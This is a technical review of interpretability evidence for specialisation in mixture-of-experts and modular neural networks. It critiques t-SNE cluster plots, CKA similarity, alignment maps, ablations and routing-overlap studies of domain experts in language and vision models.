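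In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that such results reflect how networks distribute information over many units and are not illusions. They apply the check to the small network's third hidden number, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the true carrier of the input. After they discard the portion that doesn't affect the output, the patch moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the correct carrier.

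This result depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than length 1. When Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, the patch moves the output all the way to 5. (According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would increase the shortfall, but the arithmetic gives the opposite.) But the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, so Wu and colleagues are right that the check cannot identify the true carrier in this network. This may be because the network's output depends on only one direction. In GPT-2, the check did distinguish the two cases.

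Wu and colleagues' other objections concern the evidence from GPT-2. The direction in layer 8 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a null result. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that several components often contribute to one answer, and that three components with such an effect would reliably change it. Wu and colleagues also point out that in a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Such a direction could simply force the desired answer, so researchers should test it on examples they did not use to find it.

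The two groups got nearly the same results in the first task, where patching changed about 4% of answers in layer 8 and 70–75% in the running sum. They disagree mainly about how to interpret these results. Makelov and colleagues' warning applies to claims about location whether or not one calls the effect an illusion. If patching a whole expert leaves the model's answers unchanged, a successful patch along one direction inside that expert is poor evidence that the model normally uses the expert for the task.

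### Maps that fit any network

Distributed alignment search looks for directions in activation space, but a network may encode a domain in a more complicated way. More flexible methods use an alignment map, a function that converts activations into variables, such as whether the subject is law, in a proposed algorithm. The researcher converts the activations, replaces one variable with its value for another input, converts the variables back into activations, and checks whether the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

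*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proved that this test becomes meaningless if the map can be any reversible function. Under mild assumptions, such as that different inputs produce different activations, some map will perfectly match any given network to any given algorithm. Roughly speaking, a flexible enough map can identify the input from the activations, calculate what the algorithm would output, and produce new activations that lead to that output, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

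They demonstrated this on the task of choosing the right name. With flexible maps, language models with random weights matched the algorithm's predictions 100% of the time, although they could not do the task. Requiring a linear map avoids this problem but can miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. However, the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed, which suggests comparing trained models with untrained ones. A researcher who finds a "law" variable in an expert should therefore report how complex the map is and whether an equally complex map also succeeds on an untrained model.

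### What a clean result supports

If erasing or patching a domain distinction changes the model's answers as predicted, and comparable random changes do not, the result supports the fourth of the five claims, that the output depends on the distinction. A double dissociation with controls for size and use also supports the fifth, that the dependence runs through a particular part, but it does not rule out contributions from other parts. Both results can occur without visible clusters.

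Whether the distinction is one of meaning still depends on the inputs. Suppose all the legal questions in the earlier example came from court opinions. Part B might then process case citations, which would explain why removing it lowers the score by 25 points. If removing it lowers the score by 24 points on legal questions from an encyclopedia and an advice forum, B probably does something for law more generally. If the drop is only 2 points, citations are the better explanation. Roland and colleagues took a similar precaution with their training data. Their cybersecurity papers came from arXiv, so they included arXiv papers on other subjects in the general data and processed them in the same way. Switching off the cybersecurity module should then remove knowledge of the subject rather than familiarity with the format.

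The choice of comparison tasks also limits how precisely a researcher can describe what a part does. In Jin and colleagues' biology models, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the questions on a general test but accounted for 57–75% of the drop in score. The clean-up and the removal of experts had affected more than hazardous biology. Similarly, part B might matter as much for history or formal prose as for law, and testing only mathematics and law would not show this.

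## Do separate clouds show that sub-models have divided the work?

Some researchers plot a model's learned features and colour each dot by the sub-model that produced it. If the colours separate, the researchers conclude that the sub-models have taken on different roles.

The cancer-survival model ME-Mamba has three experts. One processes image patches from a tissue slide, another processes six groups of gene measurements, and the third, the Synergistic Expert, combines the two kinds of data. Zhang and colleagues used t-SNE to plot the experts' outputs on five cancer datasets, with a different colour for each expert. The colours hardly overlapped, so they inferred that the experts had complementary roles. Each expert's dots also fell into about four groups. Because the model divides survival times into four intervals, they concluded that each expert had learned patterns relevant to survival.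 But the plots don't mark survival times, so they don't show whether patients in the same group survived for similar lengths of time.

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2023) draw a similar conclusion in *Beyond Sharing* about a model that detects faults in computer systems. The model predicts many measurements, such as processor load, and raises an alarm when its predictions are far off. Five experts process the same recent readings, and a gate combines their outputs with different weights for each measurement. In a t-SNE plot of the experts' 128-number outputs, each expert's outputs formed a separate group. The paper says that this "further proves" the experts' ability to pick out distinct features.

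### What the ablations support

Both papers also report ablations, which are better evidence than the plots but support narrower claims. Zhang and colleagues measured how often their model correctly ranked pairs of patients by survival, where guessing scores 0.5. The average score was 0.733 for the full model and 0.686 without the Synergistic Expert, so combining the two kinds of data in a dedicated component helps. They never removed either of the other two experts and changed only the order in which those experts processed their inputs.

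One comparison in the paper raises doubts about how much the image and gene experts complement each other. Without the Synergistic Expert, the two together scored 0.686, while a simpler network that used only gene data scored 0.682. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in design, but a large contribution from the images should have produced a bigger gain.

Si and colleagues replaced their experts and gates with one shared network that had the same number of convolution filters. The F1 score, which penalises both missed faults and false alarms, fell from 0.976 to 0.956 on server data, and from 0.933 to 0.849 and 0.921 to 0.749 on data from two water systems. Gated experts therefore suit this problem better than one shared network. However, the researchers did not remove the experts one at a time to see which measurements each was needed for. Five experts with similar roles might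 also improve the predictions, because combining several estimates can cancel out some of their errors.

### Identical outputs in separate clouds

Suppose expert 2 outputs exactly what expert 1 outputs plus a constant vector *c* of length 20, and any two outputs of the same expert are less than 3 apart. Outputs from different experts are then more than 17 apart, and a plot shows two separate clouds. The gap also exists in the full feature space, where the silhouette score is above 0.82 and the offset accounts for more than 95% of the variance.

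Yet both clouds carry the same information. If a linear probe with weights *w* and constant *b* can read the domain from an output *x* of expert 1, the same weights work for expert 2 after a change to the constant:

$$w \cdot (x + c) + (b - w \cdot c) = w \cdot x + b$$

The offset also adds little to the model's computation. If a layer combines the two experts with weights $g_1$ and $g_2$ that sum to 1, its output is

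$$g_1 E_1 + g_2 (E_1 + c) = E_1 + g_2 c$$

With fixed weights, expert 2 contributes only a constant. If the weights vary with the input, the term $g_2 c$ carries information about how the router weighted the experts to later layers, but that information comes from the router.

Networks that start from different random weights tend to differ in a similar way, because their coordinates are unrelated. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) notes that hidden neurons in different networks have no natural correspondence. Suppose a network represents two documents as (10, 1) and (10, 3). A copy with its two neurons swapped represents them as (1, 10) and (3, 10), and works equally well if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. The two documents are 2 apart within each network, but points from different networks are 10 to 13 apart.

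In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) initialised one model 25 times with different random weights, gave every copy the same data without training any of them, and made a UMAP plot of the outputs. Each copy formed its own cloud, although the copies could not have divided any work because they had not learned anything. PCA plots showed the same pattern, and so did plots of the outputs for random noise.

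The clouds form because each network's outputs point in similar directions. In one untrained image network, the average cosine similarity between outputs was 0.99. Two outputs with that similarity, scaled to length 1, are about 0.14 apart. If another copy's outputs pointed in a perpendicular direction, the two clouds would be about 1.41 apart, ten times as far. Liang and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, most of the variation in a deep untrained network's outputs comes from the random weights rather than the inputs.

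Clouds can stay separate even when training is meant to make two sub-models agree. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and it is trained to give similar outputs for an image and its caption. Liang and colleagues still found the two encoders' outputs in completely separate regions. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports that a difference between the encoders' average outputs explains most of this gap, but not all.

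The cause of the gap is less certain. Liang and colleagues attribute it to the random starting weights and a training loss that preserves the separation, but *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) reports that a gap emerged even when training started without one. CLIP still shows that two sub-models trained to agree can form separate clouds.

ME-Mamba's image and gene experts have separate parameters and receive different data, so separate clouds are unsurprising. Both experts might still estimate the same thing, such as how aggressive a tumour is. In the fault-detection model, all five experts receive the same readings, but each has its own weights. A plot of these experts before training would show how much of the separation was already there.

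### Comparing outputs with CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two networks or experts arrange the same inputs, without requiring their coordinates to match. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing neural networks. Let *X* be a table of expert 1's outputs, with one row per input, and *Y* the same table for expert 2. After subtracting each column's average, linear CKA is

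$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert}$$

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator is large when pairs of inputs that are similar according to one expert are also similar according to the other. If each expert outputs a single number, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation.

Subtracting the averages removes any constant offset, so the two islands have a CKA of exactly 1. CKA also stays the same if you reorder the neurons, rotate the space or multiply all the outputs by the same number. Kornblith and colleagues deliberately designed it to change under some reversible linear changes. They proved that a measure unaffected by all of them cannot distinguish between representations that have at least as many independent dimensions as there are inputs. In their experiments, CKA identified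 corresponding layers in networks trained from different random weights, where earlier measures failed.

CKA can also mislead in both directions, as a few constructed cases show:

| Expert 2's outputs compared with expert 1's | Linear CKA |
|---|---|
| The same, plus a constant | 1 |
| The same, with the neurons reordered | 1 |
| A shared number with variance 100, and an unrelated second number with variance 1 | 0.9999 |
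| The same single number, plus an unrelated one with ten times the variance | 0.10 |
| Entirely unrelated, with 7,168 dimensions and 2,000 inputs | about 0.78 |

In the third case, each expert has its own second number, and expert 1's could distinguish law from medicine. CKA would barely register this difference between the experts, because it gives most weight to directions with large variance. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) reports that CKA failed a test of its sensitivity to principal components. The fourth case has the opposite problem, because irrelevant noise can lower the CKA of otherwise identical representations. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives this effect mathematically.

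The last case arises by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the CKA of unrelated representations rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs. If the variance is equal in all *d* dimensions, CKA for *n* inputs is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). Real activations usually vary more in some directions than others, which lowers this figure.

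Gröger and colleagues find the chance level with a permutation test that shuffles the pairing between inputs and expert 2's outputs. They also recommend comparing nearest neighbours, because two unrelated representations share on average only *k*/(*n* − 1) of their *k* nearest neighbours among *n* inputs. For ten neighbours and 2,000 inputs, that is 0.5%. In the offset example, the experts agree on every neighbour.

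Even a well-calibrated CKA score is weak evidence of what the experts do for the model. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes work by Davari and others, who altered several layers of a network to produce CKA scores they had chosen in advance, with almost no effect on the network's function. A low CKA therefore doesn't establish that the experts have divided the work, although a high one is a good reason to doubt that a gap between clouds reflects different roles.

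### A plot that also showed duplicates

Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, also found clusters by expert but looked more closely at what the experts had in common. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and hope each matches something a person could describe. The switch version splits the dictionary among several experts, and a router sends each activation to only one.

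The dots in their t-SNE plots are the features' own weight vectors, not outputs for particular inputs. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder vector, which is the direction the feature adds to the sum. With eight experts and about 65,000 features, the encoder vectors clustered by expert, while the decoder vectors were more diffuse. The dots that seemed isolated around the edge of the encoder plot were tight groups of features that several experts had each learned separately.

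Such duplication is expected when only one expert processes each activation. If two experts receive inputs that require a feature for, say, legal terms, both have to learn it. Mudide and colleagues could check for duplicates directly because all the vectors belong to the same 768-dimensional activation space of GPT-2, so their coordinates have the same meaning in every expert. The outputs of separately initialised networks don't share coordinates in this way.

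Mudide and colleagues counted a decoder vector as a likely duplicate if its cosine similarity with another was above 0.9. In the switch versions, 5–10% of the vectors did, compared with almost none in an ordinary sparse autoencoder. They also matched each feature in one expert with the most similar feature in another. For random blocks of an ordinary autoencoder's dictionary, the average similarity was about 0.2. Every pair among 16 experts exceeded this, and some pairs were highly similar, although one expert had little in common with most of the others. The clusters in the encoder plot alone would have suggested a much cleaner division than the moderate specialisation the researchers conclude the experts have.

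### A test with known sub-tasks

A division of labour is easier to test for when the researcher knows the sub-tasks. Béna and Goodman designed their two-module network for this purpose. Each module receives an image of one handwritten digit. The network should output the first digit if both are odd or both are even, and the second digit otherwise. For 4 and 8 the answer is 4, and for 4 and 7 it is 7. Each module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other module only a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

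Each module has 25 neurons, all connected to one another. The researchers control the fraction *p* of the 625 possible connections from each module to the other. They measure structural modularity with a standard score, *Q*, which compares the share of connections inside modules with the share expected by chance:

$$Q = \frac{1 - p}{2(1 + p)}$$

*Q* is 0 when every possible connection is present and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the connections between modules disappear. A *Q* of 0.4 corresponds to about 69 connections in each direction.

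They measured specialisation in three ways:

- **Module probing:** They probe one module's state for each digit. A specialised module reveals its own digit but not the other.
- **Module ablation:** They train a readout to identify the digits from both modules' states, then mask one module. If the module is specialised, this harms recognition of one digit much more than the other.
- **Correlation of hidden states:** They hold one digit fixed and vary the other. A specialised module's state should stay similar as long as its own digit doesn't change.

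They rescale each measure so that 0 means no link between a module and a digit and 1 means a perfect link. A module's specialisation is the difference between its scores for the two digits. Suppose a probe on each module identifies that module's own digit 95% of the time and the other digit 85% of the time. Random guessing is right 10% of the time, so the rescaled scores are 0.94 and 0.83, and specialisation is only 0.11 out of 1.

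All three measures stayed low even when *Q* was above 0.4, and rose sharply only near the maximum. The modules usually shared far more than the one bit they needed. A plot coloured by module would probably not have shown this, because the modules start from different random weights and could form separate clouds no matter how much information they share.

Specialisation was also much weaker when both modules received both digits, and it then appeared mainly when the modules were too small to recognise both digits alone. The experts in Si and colleagues' model similarly all receive the same readings. Specialisation could also change while the network processed a single pair of images. In well-connected networks, it collapsed as soon as the modules began to communicate, so the result can depend on when a researcher records the activations.

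### Why the measures agreed

The agreement between the three measures is reassuring, but the experiment's design made it likely. Each module receives its own digit, so information about the other digit can reach it only through the connections between modules. Adding connections makes the other digit easier to decode from a module, makes that module less necessary for recognising its own digit, and makes its state depend on both digits. In a large mixture-of-experts model, nobody knows the sub-tasks in advance and information can take many routes, so the measures could easily disagree.

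The probing and ablation measures are also similar, because both use a newly trained readout to identify digits. The ablation therefore tests where that readout gets its information, not whether the original network needs the module to produce its answer.

A new readout can succeed even when the modules have learned nothing. In an earlier version of the study, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) used modules of 100 neurons. They found that retraining the full readout gave excellent results even when the connections inside the modules were random and untrained, because the neurons retained enough information about the image for the readout to learn to recognise the digit by itself.

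They solved this problem by placing a layer of only five neurons between each module and its readout. They trained the whole network on the main task, then froze everything except the readout and retrained it to identify one digit. Five neurons can indicate which of ten digits a module has recognised but can't carry much else about the image, so the readout's success depends more on what the module computed. By this measure, specialisation began to rise only when *Q* exceeded 0.49, which means fewer than about 100 of the 10,000 possible connections between modules in each direction.

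The three measures can agree and still miss a division of labour. In some of the 2025 networks, each module had its own output, and the more confident module determined the answer. Often one module ended up determining every answer while the other supplied it with context. The module that determines the answers needs information about both digits, so it scores as poorly specialised on all three measures, even though the two modules have different roles.

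## Do the experts in language and vision models specialise by domain?

Béna and Goodman knew which digit each module received, but nobody assigns subjects to the experts in a large mixture-of-experts model. Researchers have to work out from the model's behaviour whether any expert specialises in law or medicine, and the studies they published in 2026 seem to contradict each other. Marsili and colleagues report strong specialisation by domain. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that all domains rely mostly on the same few experts. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts do narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that individual neurons specialise by domain, inside experts that serve several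 domains.

Much of this conflict arises because the researchers measured different things. The real disagreement is mostly about how far text from different domains shares experts.

### Image patches and text tokens

Marsili and colleagues studied three models that process both images and text. The clearest division they found was between experts that mostly process images and experts that mostly process text. In Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, 462 experts processed image patches at least 95% of the time.

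Their main t-SNE plot shows 9,000 image patches and 9,000 text tokens from layer 18 of the same model. The inputs came from six datasets on medicine, mathematics and remote sensing (pictures of the ground from aircraft or satellites). The image patches formed tight clusters in which datasets from the same domain overlapped, while the text tokens were more spread out. Other layers and the other two models gave similar plots.

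These dots represent the vectors that enter the layer, before any expert has processed them. The plot therefore suggests that the router could sort image patches by domain, but not that it does, or that the experts then process each domain differently.

Marsili and colleagues also measured kNN purity in the full feature space, using 12 datasets of images and 12 of text. Image patches had higher purity when grouped by dataset than by average colour or by position in the image. Text tokens had higher purity when grouped by part of speech than by dataset.

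The image result measures purity by dataset. Four of the 12 datasets are medical, so a patch whose neighbours came from a different medical dataset counted as a mismatch. High purity by dataset could come from subject matter, resolution or the way each collection prepared its images. The researchers excluded only the patch itself from its neighbours, so other patches from the same image could count. These always share the patch's dataset but never its exact position, which favours dataset over position in the comparison.

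They repeated the analysis with three domains and two datasets per domain. Domain was the best label for image patches and only narrowly behind part of speech for text, so text activations reflect domain more than the first comparison suggests. But neighbours from the same dataset still counted as sharing a domain. As in the earlier example with six datasets, purity could therefore be high even if domain had no influence, and a test that excluded same-dataset neighbours could not give a p-value below 1/15.

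The overlap between datasets in the t-SNE plot is better evidence, since clusters caused only by dataset identity would have stayed apart. But the overlap could also come from shared visual traits. For example, the two remote-sensing datasets both show the ground from above.

Marsili and colleagues used TinyImageNet, a single dataset with 200 classes of objects, to separate meaning from dataset identity. For each class, they listed the experts that regularly processed its patches, then compared the lists for all 19,900 pairs of classes. They used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to measure how closely related the classes in each pair were. Related classes tended to share more experts. In one model, the correlation between semantic distance and expert overlap was −0.38, and in the other two it was −0.34 and −0.35.

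Differences between datasets can't explain this result, because every image came from the same dataset. However, the test covers kinds of object, such as trains and cats, and doesn't show why medical and mathematical images form separate clusters. The relationship is also modest, with semantic distance accounting for about 14% of the variation in overlap (a correlation of −0.38).

Related objects also tend to look alike. Marsili and colleagues point out that some pairs with high overlap look quite different, such as jellyfish and sea slugs, or tabby cats and golden retrievers. But jellyfish and sea slugs both appear under water, and cats and retrievers both have fur. A stronger test would measure the visual similarity of every pair and check whether meaning still predicts the overlap.

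### Choosing experts to fine-tune

Marsili and colleagues used a method called ExpertLens to choose which experts to fine-tune for a domain. It takes each expert's row of weights in the router and multiplies it by the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its final activations into scores for words:

$$z_i = U w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the row for expert *i*, *U* is the output matrix, and $z_i$ holds one score for each token in the vocabulary. ExpertLens takes the ten highest-scoring tokens and uses a language model to identify which relate to the domain. It selects the expert if at least nine do.

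In layer 18, medical datasets activated the experts selected for medicine more than other datasets did. The pattern was similar for remote sensing and mathematics, though weaker for mathematical text. ExpertLens selects experts without example inputs, so the agreement between its selections and the routing is evidence that the routing follows something related to subject matter.

The labels are noisy. The language model labelled digits, brackets and equals signs as mathematical, and ExpertLens selected 2,768 experts for mathematics, nearly half of the model's experts. Some of these may respond to digits wherever they occur.

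Fine-tuning the selected experts matched full fine-tuning, as mentioned earlier. As a control, the researchers trained the same number of randomly chosen experts:

| Parameters trained | Mathematics | Medicine | Remote sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected experts and shared parameters | 64.6% | 53.7% | 51.9% |
| Random experts and shared parameters | 60.8% | 52.0% | 51.3% |
| All parameters | 63.8% | 53.6% | 51.6% |

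A second control used random experts drawn only from those that ExpertLens had not selected. These did worse than the selected experts in medicine and remote sensing but matched them in mathematics. The mathematics result is hard to reconcile with the first control. If the selected experts were especially good at learning mathematics, a set with none of them should do worse than the first control's mixed set, not better. Each result comes from only three runs, so chance may explain part of the difference.

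Training the shared parameters also improved performance considerably. In a separate comparison, training only the selected experts gave 52.2% in mathematics, and training the router, attention weights and output matrix as well raised this to 66.1%. The random experts matched the selected ones in number but not necessarily in how often the model used them. The results show that ExpertLens is a practical way to choose experts, but they are weak evidence that the chosen experts already held the domain's knowledge.

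### A committee that serves every domain

Wang and colleagues looked at which experts different subjects share. They grouped the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test, into nine domains and gave the questions to three language models. For each domain and layer, they averaged the router's probabilities and listed the experts with the highest averages, as many as the model uses per token.

They compared the lists with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one. The index averaged about 0.87 in all three models. When each list has eight experts, two domains therefore share between seven and eight of them on average. Two random lists of eight from a pool of 64 would share one on average.

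In these lists, they identified a "Standing Committee" of one to five experts per layer that ranked near the top in almost every domain. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5% of the routing probability.

Before looking for committees, however, Wang and colleagues required each domain's routing probabilities to form a distinct cluster, as measured by a silhouette score. It may seem odd that the domains can form separate clusters and still share nearly all their top experts. The index ignores how much weight each expert receives, as an example with four experts shows:

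| Domain | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Medicine | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

If these are the top four experts in a larger pool, the Jaccard index is 1. But the cosine distance between the two rows is 0.13. If questions within a domain are only 0.02 apart on average, the silhouette score is 0.85, and a probe could easily tell law from medicine by the routing probabilities. Routing can therefore depend on domain even when the domains share the same experts.

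Wang and colleagues give neither the threshold nor the scores, so it is unclear how distinct the clusters were. All nine domains evidently passed the threshold in the three layers for which the paper lists individual experts.

They also looked at which tokens the committees handle. Words such as "the", "in" and "which" repeatedly went to the same committee members in several domains, while technical terms were spread over many other experts. They conclude that these other experts handle domain knowledge. Their results challenge the idea that each domain has its own set of experts, but some experts may still specialise in part of a domain.

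### The effect of reading the last token

Wang and colleagues recorded the routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way whatever the subject, often with a word such as "Answer:", and in every domain the model is about to produce a letter. The domains should therefore look most alike at the last token, so reading only that token probably inflates the overlap between them.

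They did not test this directly. They repeated the search for committees on 1,000 web texts in ten languages, using DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and again found one to four dominant experts in each layer they report, so small committees are not limited to multiple-choice questions. But they grouped the texts by language instead of subject and did not report a Jaccard index, so these results can't show how much overlap between subjects remains in ordinary text.

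Across the 14 layers with both sets of results, the MMLU committees have 32 members in total. Eight of these also belong to the web-text committee in the same layer, whereas about one would do so by chance. Some experts are therefore important for both kinds of input, but most members of the MMLU committees are specific to MMLU, or at least to English.

*MoEXViz* (Raman, Bajamal and Rawassizadeh, 2026) presents a tool for displaying routing, and its example data look very different from Wang and colleagues' results. Raman and colleagues tallied which experts processed each token in five prompts per domain. In the last layer of OLMoE, the biomedical and legal prompts shared only two of their top eight experts. This gives a Jaccard index of 0.14, while the lowest layer average that Wang and colleagues found in OLMoE was 0.80.

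In the last layers of two other models, the biomedical and legal prompts shared one of their top two experts in one model and four of their top six in the other. Five prompts are too few to estimate an average, and Raman and colleagues describe such patterns only as examples. Still, the gap in OLMoE is large enough to suggest that the choice of tokens matters a great deal. Recording the routing at every token of the same MMLU questions would show whether it does.

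Wang and colleagues also suppressed the committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite one layer at a time. Accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 19%, depending on the layer. They acknowledge that they did not compare this with suppressing random experts or other experts that the model uses equally often, so the drop may only show that heavily used experts matter.

With the committee suppressed in layer 26, the model gave no answer to 38% of questions and got about 5% of the rest right. A model that had lost only the facts could still get about 25% right by guessing. Suppressing the committee therefore seems to have disrupted how the model answers multiple-choice questions, which fits the idea that the committee's members handle form more than subject matter.

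### Narrow jobs

Herbst and colleagues compared experts with the feed-forward layers of ordinary models, in which every neuron is available to every token. They trained sparse probes, which are limited to a few neurons, to detect 58 concepts such as parts of speech and features of computer code. In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron was often enough for an almost perfect F1 score, while ordinary models usually needed more neurons to do well.

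The size of this advantage is uncertain. For each concept, the researchers kept the score of the best expert in the best layer. OLMoE has 1,024 experts, so it had many more chances of a high score than an ordinary model with a few dozen layers. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it, which can leave an unbalanced sample. If 95% of the tokens show the concept, a probe that always predicts "yes" has an F1 score of 0.97.

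To describe whole experts, Herbst and colleagues found the passages in which each expert contributed most to the running sum. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each expert from 20 of these passages and the words the expert promoted. A second language model used the description to distinguish new passages in which the expert was active from passages in which other experts were active. Most descriptions had F1 scores above 0.8.

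Many of the descriptions were narrow. They included endings of chemical names, words such as "and" and "or", closing brackets in LaTeX, and the administrative geography of Iran. But one expert in OLMoE mainly processed patents and other legal documents, which is close to what people mean by a domain expert. The method could also miss broader functions, because the descriptions come only from the passages with the largest contributions.

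The researchers then wrote new sentences designed to trigger 30 of the OLMoE experts and calculated how much each expert directly raised the score of the expected next word. In most cases, the expert was among the top eight contributors in its layer. OLMoE uses only eight experts per token, so this shows little more than that the router chose the expert. The result still supports the descriptions well, because a randomly chosen expert would be in use only 12.5% of the time.

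Sentences written for other experts served as a control, and the router did not choose the expert being tested for 80% of them. A random expert would go unused 87.5% of the time, so this figure alone doesn't show that the expert is selective. Unlike an ablation, the calculation also leaves out effects that pass through later layers and can't show whether another expert would take over.

Herbst and colleagues use a specialisation score to argue against broad domains. They grouped the model's vocabulary into clusters, varying the number from 10 to 5,000. The score measures how far the words an expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers, it was much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10, and they infer that these experts perform narrow tasks.

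Dividing each large cluster into smaller ones tends to raise this score and can never lower it. An expert that promotes legal words in their usual proportions would score the same with broad or fine clusters, but one that slightly favours "plaintiff" over "statute" would score higher with fine clusters. The rise therefore shows that experts have preferences within broad groups of words, but not that the broad groups are irrelevant.

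The clusters are also made up of words rather than documents, so this score would not detect an expert that handled the word "the" only in court opinions. That expert would be a legal specialist if a domain is a kind of document.

### Domain neurons in mixed experts

Zhou and colleagues looked inside the experts of six language models. Each expert has several hundred neurons or more, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the expert's output, multiplied by the neuron's current activation. They score the importance of neuron *i* in expert *e* for a set of texts *D* with a method called Routing-Aware Magnitude Profiling (RAMP):

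$$I_i^e(D) = \lVert w_i^e \rVert \sqrt{\sum_{t \in D} \left(p^e(t)\, a_i^e(t)\right)^2}$$

The sum runs over all tokens *t*. Here *a* is the neuron's activation, *w* is its fixed vector, and *p* is the router's weight for the expert, which is zero if the router did not choose that expert. Suppose a neuron's vector has length 2, and the router uses its expert on two tokens with a weight of 0.5 each. If the activations are 3 and 4, the products are 1.5 and 2, the square root of the sum of their squares is 2.5, and the score is 5.

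The texts covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. All except code came in two formats, multiple-choice questions and free-form text, which made nine groups. Zhou and colleagues split each group into two halves of 64 documents and selected the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer for each half. The two halves of a group shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for halves from different groups and 6.25% for random selections.

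Both halves of a group came from the same datasets, so the higher figure reflects source and format as well as subject. The comparison between formats helps separate these influences. The table shows averages over all six models and four sizes of neuron set. The figure for different subjects comes from the published averages, excluding pairs of groups on the same subject.

| Texts compared | Average overlap |
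|---|---|
| Same subject, format and sources | 64% |
| Same subject, different format | 35% |
| Different subjects | 15% |
| Random selections | 6% |

Changing the format, which usually also meant changing datasets, reduced the overlap by 29 points. Texts on the same subject still shared more than twice as many neurons as texts on different subjects. Of the text results in these studies, this one comes closest to separating subject from source. However, one of the four "subjects" is the Chinese language, which may raise the average.

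Vocabulary is an alternative explanation, because a router that responds only to words would still use different experts for law and medicine. Zhou and colleagues checked tokens that occur in all the domains and found that most of the gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap remained. Context therefore seems to matter too, though this could include the format of the text as well as its subject.

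The experts were mixed, but the neurons important to each group of texts were not spread evenly among them. For each group, the researchers took the neurons that were important to that group alone and looked for experts that held more of them than expected. These experts made up only 13–23% of the total but held 66–83% of those neurons. The average expert held more than expected for between one and two of the nine groups.

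The router also sent the enriched experts for a group a larger share of tokens from that group than from the others, by 4 to 26 percentage points depending on the model. The neurons also differed within experts, which a plot with one dot per expert would not show. The two halves of each group shared 22 to 40 points more neurons than expected from the number of important neurons in each expert alone.

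Zhou and colleagues also conclude from ablating a domain's top neurons that the model relies on them. Some drop in performance is unsurprising, because the score selects the neurons that contribute most to the output. To show specialisation, the ablation has to reduce performance on that domain more than on others, and more than removing equally active neurons does.

One of their pruning experiments comes closer to this. They removed half of the expert neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B, keeping those most important across eleven groups of texts. The pruned model scored only 4.0% on MBPP, a programming test. When they chose the neurons using only the five free-form groups, it scored 66.8%, but its performance on multiple-choice tests fell from more than 90% of the original model's level to 80%. The neurons a model needs therefore depend on the task, but the trade-off here was between formats, not subjects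 such as law and medicine.

### What an expert receives and what it responds to

Even when a router sends an expert one category of input, the expert may respond to something other than that category. In *Beyond Routing*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026) trained small image models with 4, 8 or 16 experts, two of which process each image. The training used no category labels and rewarded the models for producing similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph.

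A t-SNE plot of the routing and a chart of image categories suggested that experts specialised in kinds of object such as birds, trucks or planes. The researchers then bypassed the router, ran every image through every expert, and measured the length of each output vector. One expert seemed to specialise in deer in the original dataset. On a more varied set of images, it responded most to grainy textures, which the deer photographs also had.

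They also tried to predict each expert's behaviour from 66 properties that people use to compare objects, such as "animal-related" or "metallic". In the model with four experts, these properties explained 42–54% of the variation in the router's scores but only 13–20% of the variation in the size of the experts' responses. For one expert, whether the object was related to animals best predicted routing, while a fine-grained pattern best predicted its response.

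All four experts were about equally good at telling categories apart, although they responded most strongly to different images. But when the researchers trained ten models from different random starting weights, the experts mostly fell into the same two groups, one for living or natural things and one for artificial objects.

These results don't show that large models work the same way. The models had only about 46 million parameters, and forcing an image through an expert that wouldn't normally receive it creates unusual activations. But the deer example shows why Marsili and colleagues need a test of visual similarity before they can attribute shared experts to meaning.

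The UMAP plots in MoEXViz require similar caution. Each dot represents an expert in one layer, described by how often it processes tokens from each of six domains. The tool colours the dot by the domain with the highest frequency. UMAP places experts with similar frequencies together, so dots of the same colour will tend to group even if the frequencies are random. The colours help users find experts to inspect, but their grouping is not independent evidence of specialisation.

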